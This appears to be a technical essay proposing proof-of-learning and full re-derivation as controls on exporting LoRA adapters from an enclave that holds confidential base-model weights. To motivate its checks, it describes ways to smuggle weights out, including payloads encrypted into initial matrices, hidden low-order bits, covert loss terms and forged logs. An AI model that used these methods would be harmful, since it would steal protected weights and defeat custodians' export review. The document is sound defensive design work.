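# Proof-of-learning for exported adapters: checking that a fine-tune came from its declared training run

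## What the custodian has to establish before an adapter leaves

Proof-of-learning methods check whether a model's weights came from its declared training run. The trainer keeps a log during training, and a verifier later repeats some or all of the logged steps to see whether they lead to the same weights. Computer scientists developed these methods for disputes over who owns a model and for training outsourced to other people's machines. The methods may also help decide which files can leave a secure research environment.

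Suppose a company keeps the weights of a large language model, the base model, confidential. It lets outside researchers work with the model inside an enclave, a controlled computing environment from which files leave only after review. A custodian runs the enclave and decides on exports. A researcher asks to take out a 160-megabyte file. She describes it on her form as a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes how the base model behaves, and says she trained it on 20,000 medical questions. The custodian opens the file and finds tens of millions of numbers, with nothing to show where they came from.

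That file size is realistic. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), a study of publicly shared adapters, lists one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 160 megabytes and another at 640. At two bytes per parameter, a base model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes, so someone could take the whole model out in a hundred files the size of the researcher's. The custodian therefore needs more than her word that training produced the numbers in the file.

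### How training produces an adapter

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and training changes them in many small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's average error on them (the loss) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, step i is

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

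where L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the base weights frozen. For a weight matrix W₀ it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, write it. Here r is the rank, the small inner dimension that A and B share, and α is a scaling constant. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, its A and B together hold 65,536. The adapter is the collection of these small matrices and contains no copy of W₀, which is why a custodian might consider releasing it at all. W₀ does shape every gradient that trains A and B, however, so even an honest adapter can carry some information about the base model.

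A usable checkpoint is a copy of the whole training state, because each training step depends on more than the weights. Most fine-tunes use an optimizer such as AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each trained parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to scale the next update. These averages are the optimizer state. The program also draws pseudo-random numbers, for instance to set the starting values of A and to shuffle the examples. The seed, the number that starts the generator, determines these draws. Xia and colleagues count all of this as part of the training state, along with the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule. If a checkpoint lacks any of these, a rerun from it can take a different path, even if the saved weights look plausible.

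The last ingredient is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Giving the custodian a hash in advance is called a commitment. A researcher who gives the custodian the hash of her dataset on Monday cannot swap the dataset on Friday without the custodian noticing.

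### The claim, and how it can be false

With these terms, the researcher's declaration becomes a function:

adapter = Train(base model, data, order, seed, code, settings)

She declares everything in the brackets, and the custodian has to establish that the function, given those inputs, returns the file she wants to export. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, pose almost the same problem for a customer who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a proprietary model. The customer knows the dataset, the hyperparameters and the hash of the starting weights, and wants to verify that the agreed number of training steps from those weights produced the checkpoint the provider claims.

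The declaration should include the batch order and random seed because the dataset and training settings alone don't determine the final weights. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, a framework for verifying training in scientific work, point out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starts end at different and equally valid weights. Nobody can therefore check a claim like "trained on this dataset at this learning rate" by repeating the training. If the declaration also fixes the starting state and the sequence of batches, the custodian can rerun the training and compare the resulting weights with the adapter's. They may still not match exactly. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying training by replay, allows for small differences between honest runs on different devices, which can add up floating-point numbers in a different order.

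In the simplest case of a false declaration, no training took place. The researcher could write whatever she likes into a file of the right shape, including a compressed piece of the base model. An adapter full of arbitrary numbers would be easy to detect because it would wreck the model's output, but she could instead start from a working adapter and hide her payload in the least significant digits. Inspecting the training log will not settle whether training took place. Nguyen and colleagues tested runs fabricated from genuine training statistics, and no statistical detector they tried could tell these from honest runs. Re-executing parts of the run did catch them. Their models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, but the detectors' failure has little to do with size, because statistics copied from real training look real.

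Training may also have used data or settings other than those declared. Xia and colleagues list many variants, among them skipped steps, smaller batches, a cheaper base model, a false learning rate, undeclared data and manipulated randomness. All of these matter to the custodian because it approved a particular run. A researcher with permission to train on medical questions could have trained on text designed to make the adapter memorise something confidential. The custodian would also want to catch innocent errors. *Audit Before You Merge* found faults in two public adapters that could be simple mistakes. One was made for the wrong base model, and the other had an empty update, so anyone merging it with others was merging one fewer than they thought.

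The custodian could instead try to infer from the adapter file what data it was trained on. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) investigates whether a classifier can identify the subject area of an adapter's training data, even for datasets it has never seen. A reliable classifier might expose an adapter that was declared as medical but trained on computer code. It would not catch a researcher who trained on the declared subject but added a few hundred records of her own.

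Finally, someone may have altered the file after an honest run. This is the easiest case to deal with, provided the enclave's own software hashes the adapter as soon as training ends. At export, the custodian hashes the file again and compares the two values, which takes seconds. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, describe an existing, related tool for research environments that hold confidential data. It detects when a researcher has changed a model's hyperparameters without retraining it, and prepares a report for the staff who review exports.

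Hashes alone cannot show that an adapter came from its declared training run. Jin and colleagues compare hashes to check the integrity of stored files, but rerun the computation to check that it was correct. A researcher could fabricate an adapter and then compute a valid hash of it. Replaying only the end of a run can also miss an earlier edit. Xia and colleagues note that if someone alters a checkpoint and then resumes normal training, every later step can be correct given the altered state.

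### Proof-of-learning as first proposed

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for two uses. The first is resolving disputes in which two parties claim the same model, perhaps because one of them stole it. The real trainer can show how the weights developed, while a thief has only the final weights. The second is outsourced training, in which a model's owner spreads the work over other people's machines and wants to know that the updates they send back are real, not the product of faulty hardware or sabotage.

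In both cases the trainer (the "prover") saves the weights at intervals, and records which data points went into each step, hashes of those data points, and the hyperparameters. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition of a valid log. It is a sequence of states θᵢ and batches xᵢ such that, for every i,

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where g is the training step, d is a distance between sets of weights and ε is a tolerance. In other words, a verifier who starts from any recorded state and applies the recorded batch must land close to the next recorded state.

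Jia and colleagues took their idea of security partly from proof-of-work, the technique by which a Bitcoin miner demonstrates that it has spent computing effort. They state it in terms of expected costs:

cost of verifying ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of spoofing

A spoof is a log that passes verification although the declared training did not produce the weights. Jia and colleagues also count a log that an adversary produces by redoing the training. They call this an "honest" spoof because the adversary gained nothing from having the stolen weights, and they call a spoof "dishonest" only if it takes less computation than training. They argued that working backwards from the final weights to a plausible starting point takes at least as much computation as training forwards, but later researchers built spoofs that passed the check with less computation than training requires.

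### Why the export problem is different

Requiring a forgery to be at least as expensive as training makes sense against a thief who wants credit for work they didn't do, or a contractor who wants payment for it. A researcher who wants to smuggle out part of a confidential model isn't trying to save computation. If an honest adapter costs $50 to train and a forged transcript costs $5,000, the cost requirement is met, but a researcher who spends the $5,000 still gets out what the custodian was trying to protect. The custodian needs a stronger guarantee, that no transcript passes unless the declared run produces the file, however much the researcher is willing to spend.

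| | Ownership dispute | Outsourced training | Adapter export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | Someone who says they trained the model | A hired or volunteer machine | The researcher |
| Who checks it | A court or other neutral party | The model's owner | The custodian |
| What a cheat wants | Credit for someone else's model | Payment without work, or disruption | To get information out, or an unapproved adapter |
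| Is an expensive spoof a problem? | Hardly | Hardly, unless the aim is sabotage | Yes |
| What the verifier holds at the start | Often only what the parties submit | The model and usually the data | The base model, the data and the machines |

Jia and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the final weights, the architecture, the hyperparameters and the whole dataset, but has no access to the original trainer's sources of randomness. In the enclave, the person making the claim is also the suspect, and she knows the seed and batch order because she chose them, unless the custodian draws them itself. She also has an easier target, because she can use any file that carries her payload, whereas the thief in an ownership dispute must account for one particular set of weights or something very close to it. Evidence that spoofing is hard in the original setting therefore does not automatically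 apply to the enclave.

The custodian has several advantages over most verifiers in the literature. When a model starts from existing weights, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for those weights, and if necessary another for the weights before them. The custodian can skip this chain and compare the declared base model with its own copy. Jin and colleagues have to run their checks inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor, because the customer isn't allowed to see the model. The custodian is allowed to see everything, so it doesn't need one. It can also have its own software write the log where the researcher can't change it, and rerun the training on the same type of machine, which removes some sources of numerical difference.

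The custodian also does not need verification to take less compute than training. That requirement matters when a run took months on a large cluster, but training an adapter is usually a much smaller job, and a custodian might reasonably repeat the whole run to check it.

### What custodians do now

As far as public documents show, no organisation yet replays training before it releases an adapter. The closest existing practice is in trusted research environments, where researchers analyse confidential records, often about health, and the secret is the data rather than a base model. Some of these environments do not let models leave. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to linked data from long-running population studies, allows them to bring AI models in but not, currently, to take them out (UK LLC, 2025). Others inspect the model. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*,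 the guidance of a Scottish health-data service, staff check the training data and then attack the finished model, with full access to its parameters, to estimate whether someone could recover individual records from it. The guidance does not mention rerunning the training. Because its tests address what a file might reveal, a file with a false account of its origin could still do well on them.

When the model itself is secret, the usual approach is to release less. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure computing services, describes evaluations in which an auditor's tests run against a lab's weights inside an enclave and only the agreed results come out. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a project on private training data in which the outside evaluator submits code and the AI developer reviews it first. A custodian could review the training code in the same way, since the researcher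 declares it as an input. But an adapter is harder to check than a table of test scores, because it is far larger and a person can't read it.

Researchers have been building replay tools for uses other than export control. Xia and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, want clients to be able to audit companies that fine-tune models for them. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) offer certificates backed by occasional replay, and a public leaderboard, so that readers can trust published results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof-of-learning among the field's unsolved verification problems. Using it to control exports is therefore a proposal based on work in other settings, and a custodian who adopts it now will have no published record of false alarms or missed forgeries from another enclave.

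## What to fix before training and what to record during it

Before training starts, the researcher submits her inputs to the custodian, who then draws a random seed. The custodian's own software records the training run. Suppose the researcher makes three passes through her 20,000 medical questions in batches of 16, which takes 3,750 training steps.

### Lodging the inputs

The custodian needs to hash its own copy of the base model, and to hash the dataset, the training code and the software image (the packaged libraries the run will use) as they enter the enclave, so that it doesn't rely on hashes the researcher supplies. It should also record the GPU driver version, because the driver usually sits outside the image.

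Hashing every example in the dataset, and then the list of hashes, helps in two ways. The log can identify the examples in each batch, and if the overall hash doesn't match, the custodian can see which record changed. The code hash also has to cover how the text is prepared, because cutting long examples at a different length or packing several into one sequence changes the gradients even though the data file stays the same.

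The researcher then registers her settings: the loss, the optimizer and its constants, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size, the number of steps, the rank, the scaling constant α, the dropout rate, the numerical precision and the target layers (the weight matrices of the base model that get an A and a B). A one-line description is not enough to identify a set-up. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists two LoRA set-ups from a single project, both with rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.0002. One puts adapters on four kinds of matrix and the other on nine, and they also differ in α, dropout, batch size and schedule.

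The custodian should accept only losses it knows. Jia and colleagues require the trainer's algorithms to come from an agreed list, and such a rule is even more important in an enclave. A researcher could register a loss with an extra term that measures the distance between the adapter and a target file. Training would then pull the adapter towards that file through genuine gradient steps, and every step would replay correctly. If the target were a compressed piece of the base model, the custodian would be certifying its theft. Jia and colleagues considered a similar trick, in which a thief adds a term that pulls the weights towards a stolen model. They dismissed it because the term requires the final weights before training has reached them, which exposes the thief. The researcher in the enclave can register her target openly as part of the code, so only a review of the loss will catch it.

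### Drawing the seed

Once the custodian holds all of this, it draws the seed. Its software can hash the lodged values together with fresh random bits ρ:

seed = H(data hash, code hash, settings hash, ρ)

In ordinary research, people pick their own seeds and often pick the same ones. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that outsiders can check any step, and used seed 42. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) also uses 42, and *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026), an object-detection study, uses 0, 42 and 1027. Predictable seeds do no harm in a paper, but a researcher who can guess the seed can prepare her data to suit it, so registering the data hash early achieves little.

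The choice that matters most here is A's starting values. In standard LoRA, B starts at zero, so that the untrained adapter has no effect, and A starts at small random values. A researcher who chose those values herself could encrypt part of the base model so that it looks random, write it into A, and train at a low learning rate. Every step would replay correctly, but much of the hidden data would remain in the finished file. At rank 16, with adapters on all the linear layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the A matrices hold about 20 million numbers. If four bits of each survived training, the file would contain 10 megabytes of hidden data.

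If the custodian draws the seed, the trainer can't arrange the batches to steer the weights, or try many seeds and keep a convenient one. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) derive the seed from the dataset's hash and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, so she can try about four billion seeds for each dataset. With a seed drawn by the custodian she gets only one, as long as she can't cancel a run and ask for another. The custodian should therefore keep a list of every seed it issues and find out what happened to the runs that never reached export. The list will rarely be short, because researchers often have good reasons to repeat an experiment with several seeds.

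If outsiders also have to trust the draw, the random bits can come from a public source. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomized study of programs that language models build from written theories, took its 16 random bits from the Randomness Beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency. The beacon publishes new random values at regular intervals, and a sealed plan specified which value to use before the beacon published it.

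### The record, step by step

Jia and colleagues arrange the trainer's record as four lists, indexed by training step: the weights (W), the indices of the examples in each batch (I), the hashes of those examples (H) and auxiliary information such as the hyperparameters, the optimizer and the loss (A). This A is unrelated to LoRA's matrix A.

Their algorithm for creating the record adds a few lines to an ordinary training loop:

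1. At the start of each pass through the data, assign examples to batches at random.
2. At each step, update the weights on the next batch.
3. Append the batch's indices, the hash of its contents and the current hyperparameters to the lists.
4. If the step number is a multiple of k, save the weights as well. Otherwise, leave a blank in W.

The record includes the hyperparameters at every step because some of them, such as the learning rate, change during the run. The data hashes stop a trainer from later inventing a dataset that fits the weights. In the original scheme, the trainer finally encrypts the record for the verifier and signs it, so that nobody else can copy it and claim the model. This step is unnecessary in an enclave, because the custodian's software writes the record and no rival is trying to claim the model.

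In the researcher's run, only the saved weights take up much space. The batch indices and hashes total less than a megabyte, so there is no reason to log them less often than every step.

### What an adapter's record needs besides

The algorithm saves weights and hyperparameters but not the optimizer's running averages, and most adapters need them. Leaving out weight decay, AdamW updates each parameter like this:

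m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

W ← W − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here g is the gradient, m and v are the running averages, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of older gradients fades, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. If a checkpoint has the right weights but no averages, and the custodian restarts the optimizer from zero, then after one gradient the correction makes m̂ equal to g and v̂ equal to g². The ratio m̂/√v̂ is then +1 or −1, so nearly every parameter moves by the full learning rate, including those that had barely been moving because their gradients were cancelling out. An honest transcript could therefore fail at the first replayed step.

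Donaghy and colleagues save and hash both averages at 32-bit precision so that a replay can restore them exactly, even though their weights have only 16 bits. Jia and colleagues saved 32-bit weights at 16 bits to halve the storage. An adapter takes little space anyway, so the saving is not worth starting the replay from a state that differs from the run's actual one.

Dropout also needs attention because it sets a random fraction of a layer's inputs to zero at each step (5 per cent in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*). The custodian only has to store the state of the random-number generator, not which inputs the program dropped. The method in *Dropout-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason, stores a seed of a few bytes and regenerates the pattern from it, but the result is bit-identical only on the same hardware and version of PyTorch, the training library. Donaghy and colleagues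 used no dropout, and a custodian could make that the default.

If the run uses several GPUs, the record should include their number and how the work was divided among them. In *Match One, Learn with Graph*, each process adds its own number to the seed, so process 3 of a run with seed 42 uses 45, and a repeat needs the same number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues note that ordinary data loaders also change the batch order when the number of workers changes, so they compute one order from the seed and then divide it among the GPUs. Python's built-in hash function can also give different values each time a program starts, so they base their shuffles on a SHA-256 hash of each data source's name instead. Many adapters are small enough that the work doesn't need to be divided among GPUs. The final ones in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* each trained on a single GPU.

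The record should also show interruptions and skipped steps. Engineering problems split the run that Donaghy and colleagues describe into seven segments. After each restart, they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier hashes. Their program also skipped 10 of the 80,957 steps under a rule about unusually large gradients. Someone replaying the run without that rule would apply ten updates that the original run skipped.

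### Hashing each checkpoint as the program writes it

The custodian's software should hash every checkpoint as soon as it is saved and store the hash where the researcher can't change it. If she could supply the hashes later, she could wait to see which segments the custodian wanted to replay and compute only those properly. Jin and colleagues also rely on the provider committing to all its hashes before the client picks what to check. Including the previous checkpoint's hash in the input to each new hash also prevents anyone from removing or inserting a checkpoint unnoticed.

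Jia and colleagues considered linking hashes in this way and decided against it, because a verifier's recomputed weights differ slightly from the originals and so hash to completely different values. Their objection applies to comparing a replay with the record, where the custodian may have to measure a distance instead. Hashes still work for the simpler job of confirming that a stored checkpoint is the one the program wrote during training.

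Hashing can be slow for large models. Donaghy and colleagues hash the complete training state at every step, which takes about 6 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the median step in the main part of their run. Jin and colleagues split each block of numbers into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the GPU and then hash the list of results. The record has to include the chunk size, because changing it changes the final hash. An ordinary processor can hash a half-gigabyte adapter checkpoint in roughly a second.

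### Checking where the run started

In the original scheme, the verifier has to decide whether the first recorded weights are a legitimate starting point. If the trainer says that they are random, Jia and colleagues apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. It measures the largest gap between two curves:

D = maxₓ |F_layer(x) − F_declared(x)|

where F_layer(x) is the share of the layer's weights below x, and F_declared(x) is the share that the declared random distribution would give. If the gap in any layer is too large to be plausible by chance, the verifier rejects the record. The test is quick to notice training. In their experiments on two image classifiers, some layer fell below the 1 per cent significance level after an average of seven updates in one model and a single update in the other, when both were still barely better than guessing.

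For an adapter, this test would be both too strict and too lax. With seven target matrices in each of 32 blocks, there are 224 A matrices to test. At a 1 per cent significance level, an honest adapter would fail at least one test about 89 per cent of the time unless the custodian tightened the threshold. The encrypted payload described above would still pass, because the test checks only how the numbers are distributed and a competent smuggler would give the payload the right distribution.

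If the trainer started from existing weights, Jia and colleagues require separate proofs for those weights and call the resulting series a chain of trust. Without it, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky initialisation. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances for each proof, so a chain of five proofs that each pass 99 per cent of the time passes about 95 per cent of the time.

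Both checks are simple for an adapter. Comparing hashes verifies the base model. For the trainable part, the custodian runs the initialization code with the seed it issued and compares the result with the first checkpoint. A must match bit for bit and B must be all zeros, so the check needs no tolerance threshold.

The custodian has to use the same random-number generator as the run. Donaghy and colleagues note that one seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, on Nvidia's GPUs and on Apple's, and that the draws on Nvidia's can depend on how the program splits up the work. The easiest solution is for the custodian's software to create A and B and pass them to the training script.

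If the researcher wants to continue from an earlier adapter, that adapter must have been verified too, but the custodian only has to look it up in its own list of verified files. Some LoRA software can also build the initial A and B from a decomposition of the base weights, an option known as PiSSA. A custodian should refuse this option because the adapter would start out containing part of the confidential model.

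### Storage and the choice of k

A matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs needs r(d_in + d_out) adapter parameters at rank r. *Turbo Connection* (2026) works this out for all the linear layers in one block of Llama 3.1 8B:

4r(4,096) + 2r(4,096 + 1,024) + 3r(4,096 + 14,336) = 81,920r

The terms cover two square attention matrices, two narrower ones and three larger matrices in the rest of the block. With rank 16 and 32 blocks, the total is 41,943,040 parameters. *L1RA* (2025), a study of LoRA variants, reports 41.94 million for Llama 3 8B at the same rank. The total also fits the size of the researcher's file, since at four bytes per parameter it comes to 160 megabytes (1,048,576 bytes each).

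The custodian should do this calculation for every export, because a file with more numbers than its declared rank and layers allow contains something undeclared. The expected count depends heavily on which layers are adapted. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* adapts only the attention matrices of a 9-billion-parameter model, which takes just 17.9 million parameters at rank 16.

A checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter, four for the weight and four for each of the two averages. That makes about 0.5 gigabytes for the researcher's adapter and about 96 for a full fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model. Her 3,750 steps would then require:

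| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Adapter | Full fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,750 | 1.9 TB | 360 TB |
| 10 | 375 | 189 GB | 36 TB |
| 75 | 50 | 25 GB | 4.8 TB |
| 1,250 (one pass through the data) | 3 | 1.5 GB | 288 GB |

Jin and colleagues' method needs far more storage, between 131 and 201 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples with Llama 3.1 8B. Their verifier works in a hardware enclave too small for the whole model, so they also save intermediate results between groups of layers. A custodian who can load the entire model doesn't need these intermediate results.

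Jia and colleagues treat one checkpoint per pass as the baseline, because people often save that many anyway. In the researcher's run, replaying even one segment would then mean repeating a third of the training. Saving checkpoints more often (a smaller k) shortens each replay, narrows down where a problem began and leaves fewer steps for numerical differences to build up. Around 50 checkpoints seems a sensible default for an adapter, since they take up 25 gigabytes, which costs very little to store.

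The custodian could reduce storage further by deleting some checkpoints and recomputing them when needed. As Jin and colleagues explain, this works only if the computation is repeatable bit for bit, because the recomputed checkpoint has to match the original hash. The custodian should test this repeatability on its own machines before relying on it. It should also set k itself before the run and always save the final state.

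### Gaps that should stop the review

Many gaps will turn out to be crashes or clerical mistakes. The custodian should stop all the same, because it can't replay a step whose inputs are missing, and a fresh run of an adapter is usually affordable. It should not go on if:

- the hash of the data, code or settings is missing, or is dated after the seed
- the researcher has received other seeds for the same experiment and can't account for them
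- the initial A and B differ in any bit from those the seed produces
- a checkpoint is missing, or no longer matches the hash from when the program wrote it
- a checkpoint lacks the optimizer averages, the step count or, if the run used dropout, the generator's state
- the batch indices don't follow from the seed, or the batch hashes don't match the lodged data
- steps are missing or repeated, and neither a logged restart nor a registered skip rule explains it
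- the type or number of GPUs, or the software, changed partway through
- the number of parameters doesn't fit the declared rank and target layers
- the file for export differs from the final checkpoint in any way that a registered conversion, such as rounding to 16 bits, doesn't reproduce exactly

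## Re-running the whole fine-tune and releasing the custodian's copy

With a complete record, the custodian can repeat the researcher's training from the first step to the last, then export the file its own run produced. The custodian should consider this option first. Jia and colleagues call duplicated execution the simplest way to check a computation, and they replay only part of a run because computing gradients takes a lot of compute. Most adapters don't need much, and repeating the medical fine-tune would take about an hour on one GPU.

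### The procedure

The rerun should use an offline machine that the researcher has never been able to log in to, with the same type and number of GPUs as the original run.

1. Start a clean environment from the registered software image, and check the hashes of the base model, data and code against the lodged values.
2. Create A and B from the seed, generate the batch order and train for the registered number of steps, saving checkpoints at the same steps as before.
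3. Compare the final adapter with the researcher's, first by hash and then, if the hashes differ, by distance.
4. Evaluate both adapters on the same tests.
5. Release the custodian's copy with a signed statement that gives its hash, the seed and the hashes of the inputs.

If the hashes match in step 3, the two sets of weights are identical and step 4 is only a formality. If they don't, the custodian can compare the checkpoints in order. For example, if the first 30 pairs match and the 31st doesn't, the runs diverged between training steps 2,250 and 2,325, and the custodian can check that part of the log for a restart or a skipped batch. On machines that never reproduce a run bit for bit, the first pair will already differ, and the custodian has to judge the size of the difference instead.

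The tests in step 4 should compare individual answers as well as average scores. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) note in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that models trained on different types of GPU can reach similar accuracy and still make very different predictions. Averages are also imprecise. On 500 questions, a model that gets 80 per cent right has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point gap between the copies means little. Counting the questions on which the two adapters disagree is more informative, provided both get identical prompts and always pick the most probable next token.

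The researcher needs these results too, because she is about to receive a file she didn't train. Any figures she publishes should come from the released copy.

### Why the custodian's copy should be the one that leaves

If the custodian reran the training, found a close match and released the researcher's file instead of the rerun copy, that file could still carry hidden data. Her adapter has about 42 million parameters at 32-bit precision. By overwriting the lowest four bits of each, she could store 21 megabytes without changing any weight by more than two parts in a million. Honest runs on different hardware can easily differ by more than that, so a tolerance loose enough to accept them would also accept her file. Rounding the file to 16 bits would erase those bits, but she could use the lowest bits that survive the rounding.

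Releasing the custodian's copy closes this channel completely. Anything she added to her file after training, or put into it during training by undeclared means, stays in the enclave, including anything in the parts of the file that aren't weights. Common adapter formats have a header with room for free text, and the custodian's software will write that header in the released copy.

A small mismatch matters much less when the custodian releases its own copy. If it released the researcher's file, it would have to ask whether the difference could contain part of the base model, and it could rarely rule that out. With its own copy, it only has to ask whether she did what she declared. If the gap is small and the two adapters answer alike, it can release its copy and note the difference in the record. If the gap is large, it should hold the export until someone has explained the difference. The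 cause may be a software fault, but she may also have trained on something else, and a custodian would want to know that before giving her another run.

Allowing the researcher to reject the custodian's copy and ask for another would accidentally reopen the channel if the runs vary, because she could choose among the results. The custodian should therefore release the first rerun that finishes without a fault.

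Re-derivation does not protect against harmful inputs, such as a loss with a hidden target, because they have the same effect in the custodian's run. The custodian still has to catch them when it reviews the declaration.

### What a rerun costs

Almost all the arithmetic in training takes place in the weight matrices. Consider a square matrix W with N rows, and one token passing through it. The derivation in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning, counts three operations:

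- the forward pass, which multiplies the input by W (N² multiply-adds)
- the backward pass to the input, which works out how the loss depends on what came into the layer (N² multiply-adds)
- the weight gradient, which works out how the loss depends on W itself (N² multiply-adds)

Full fine-tuning needs all three, or 3N² multiply-adds per token. Each multiply-add counts as two operations and the matrix has N² parameters, so this takes 6 operations per parameter per token.

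LoRA leaves W frozen and never uses its gradient, so the program can skip the third calculation. It can't skip the second, because the error signal has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones. Training A and B adds 6NR multiply-adds at rank R. The total is

2N² + 6NR

For N = 4,096 and R = 16, the second term adds only about 1.2 per cent to the first. LoRA therefore costs roughly 4 operations per parameter per token, where "parameter" means a parameter of the base model:

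operations ≈ 4 × parameters × tokens

The size of the adapter hardly matters. A rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter on the same model cost nearly the same to re-derive.

To turn operations into time, assume that each GPU completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the rated 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100. If the researcher's questions and answers average a little over 800 tokens, three passes through 20,000 of them make 50 million tokens. On an 8-billion-parameter model, that gives

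4 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

or 4,000 seconds, which is 1.1 GPU-hours. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 GPU-hours. A much larger fine-tune, of a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, needs 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 58 GPU-hours. Spread over eight GPUs, it would finish in a little over seven hours.

Prices depend on how the custodian obtains the hardware. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon's prepaid capacity is at the expensive end, at $5.97 in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

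The table also includes a real-world case. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, fine-tuned adapters for writing clinical notes, using up to 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, or up to 180 million tokens per pass. The estimate assumes an 8-billion-parameter base model.

| Base model | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 50 million | 1.1 | $3 | $7 |
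| 8 billion parameters | 180 million | 4.0 | $11 | $24 |
| 70 billion parameters | 300 million | 58 | $160 | $348 |

These are planning estimates, and real runs can take more compute. The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which Thinking Machines warn could be significant for long texts. Many training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which can add another 2 operations per parameter per token and lengthen the run by half. The custodian's own log is a better guide, since the rerun should take about as long as the original did.

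Fine-tuning is fast on newer chips. Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists results from MLPerf Training 6.0, a June 2026 industry benchmark that includes a LoRA fine-tune of Llama 2 70B. Eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips finished in 5.6 minutes (0.75 GPU-hours), eight GB200s in 7.9 minutes (1.0 GPU-hours) and eight of AMD's older MI300X chips in 28.6 minutes (3.8 GPU-hours). With 512 GB300s the job took 24 seconds but used 3.4 GPU-hours, so a custodian who can wait uses less compute with fewer chips. MLPerf measures the time a model takes to reach a set quality, so these results don't convert directly to GPU-hours per token. Vendors also tune their entries heavily. Nvidia credits part of its gains in an earlier round to a 4-bit number format, and a custodian can't switch to that format for the rerun if the original used 16 bits.

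NVIDIA also reports that the whole model in this benchmark fits on a single Blackwell Ultra GPU, the generation that includes the GB300. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, but 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. A custodian using one large GPU doesn't have to reproduce how the original run divided the model among several.

GPU prices may soon fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November 2026. Availability can change quickly, though. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows on-demand H100s sold out from February to April of the same year. A custodian of confidential weights will probably use its own machines anyway, so its main loss would be the research those machines could have been doing. For small adapters, an hour of a reviewer's time will cost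 more than the GPUs.

### Where re-derivation stops being cheap

The cost grows with the number of exports. A custodian that re-derived 200 of the 70-billion-parameter adapters every month would need about 11,700 GPU-hours a month. That would keep 16 GPUs running continuously and cost roughly $32,000 at the lower price.

Hyperparameter sweeps can produce that many files from a single project. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. A similar sweep over ten ranks and eight learning rates would produce 80 adapters. If the researcher wants to export only the best, the custodian repeats one run. If her study is about how the adapters differ, she may want all 80, and re-deriving them at 58 GPU-hours each would cost nearly $13,000. The custodian could reasonably ask her to export the measurements and a handful of adapters instead.

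Fine-tunes of very large base models are hard to re-run mainly because of the memory they need. For a trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter for each token, a fine-tune on 300 million tokens would take about 830 GPU-hours, or $2,300. But the weights alone fill 2 terabytes at 16 bits, so the custodian would have to reserve at least 25 H100s at once, and in practice 32, for more than a day. Many models of this size are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation but not the memory needed to hold the weights.

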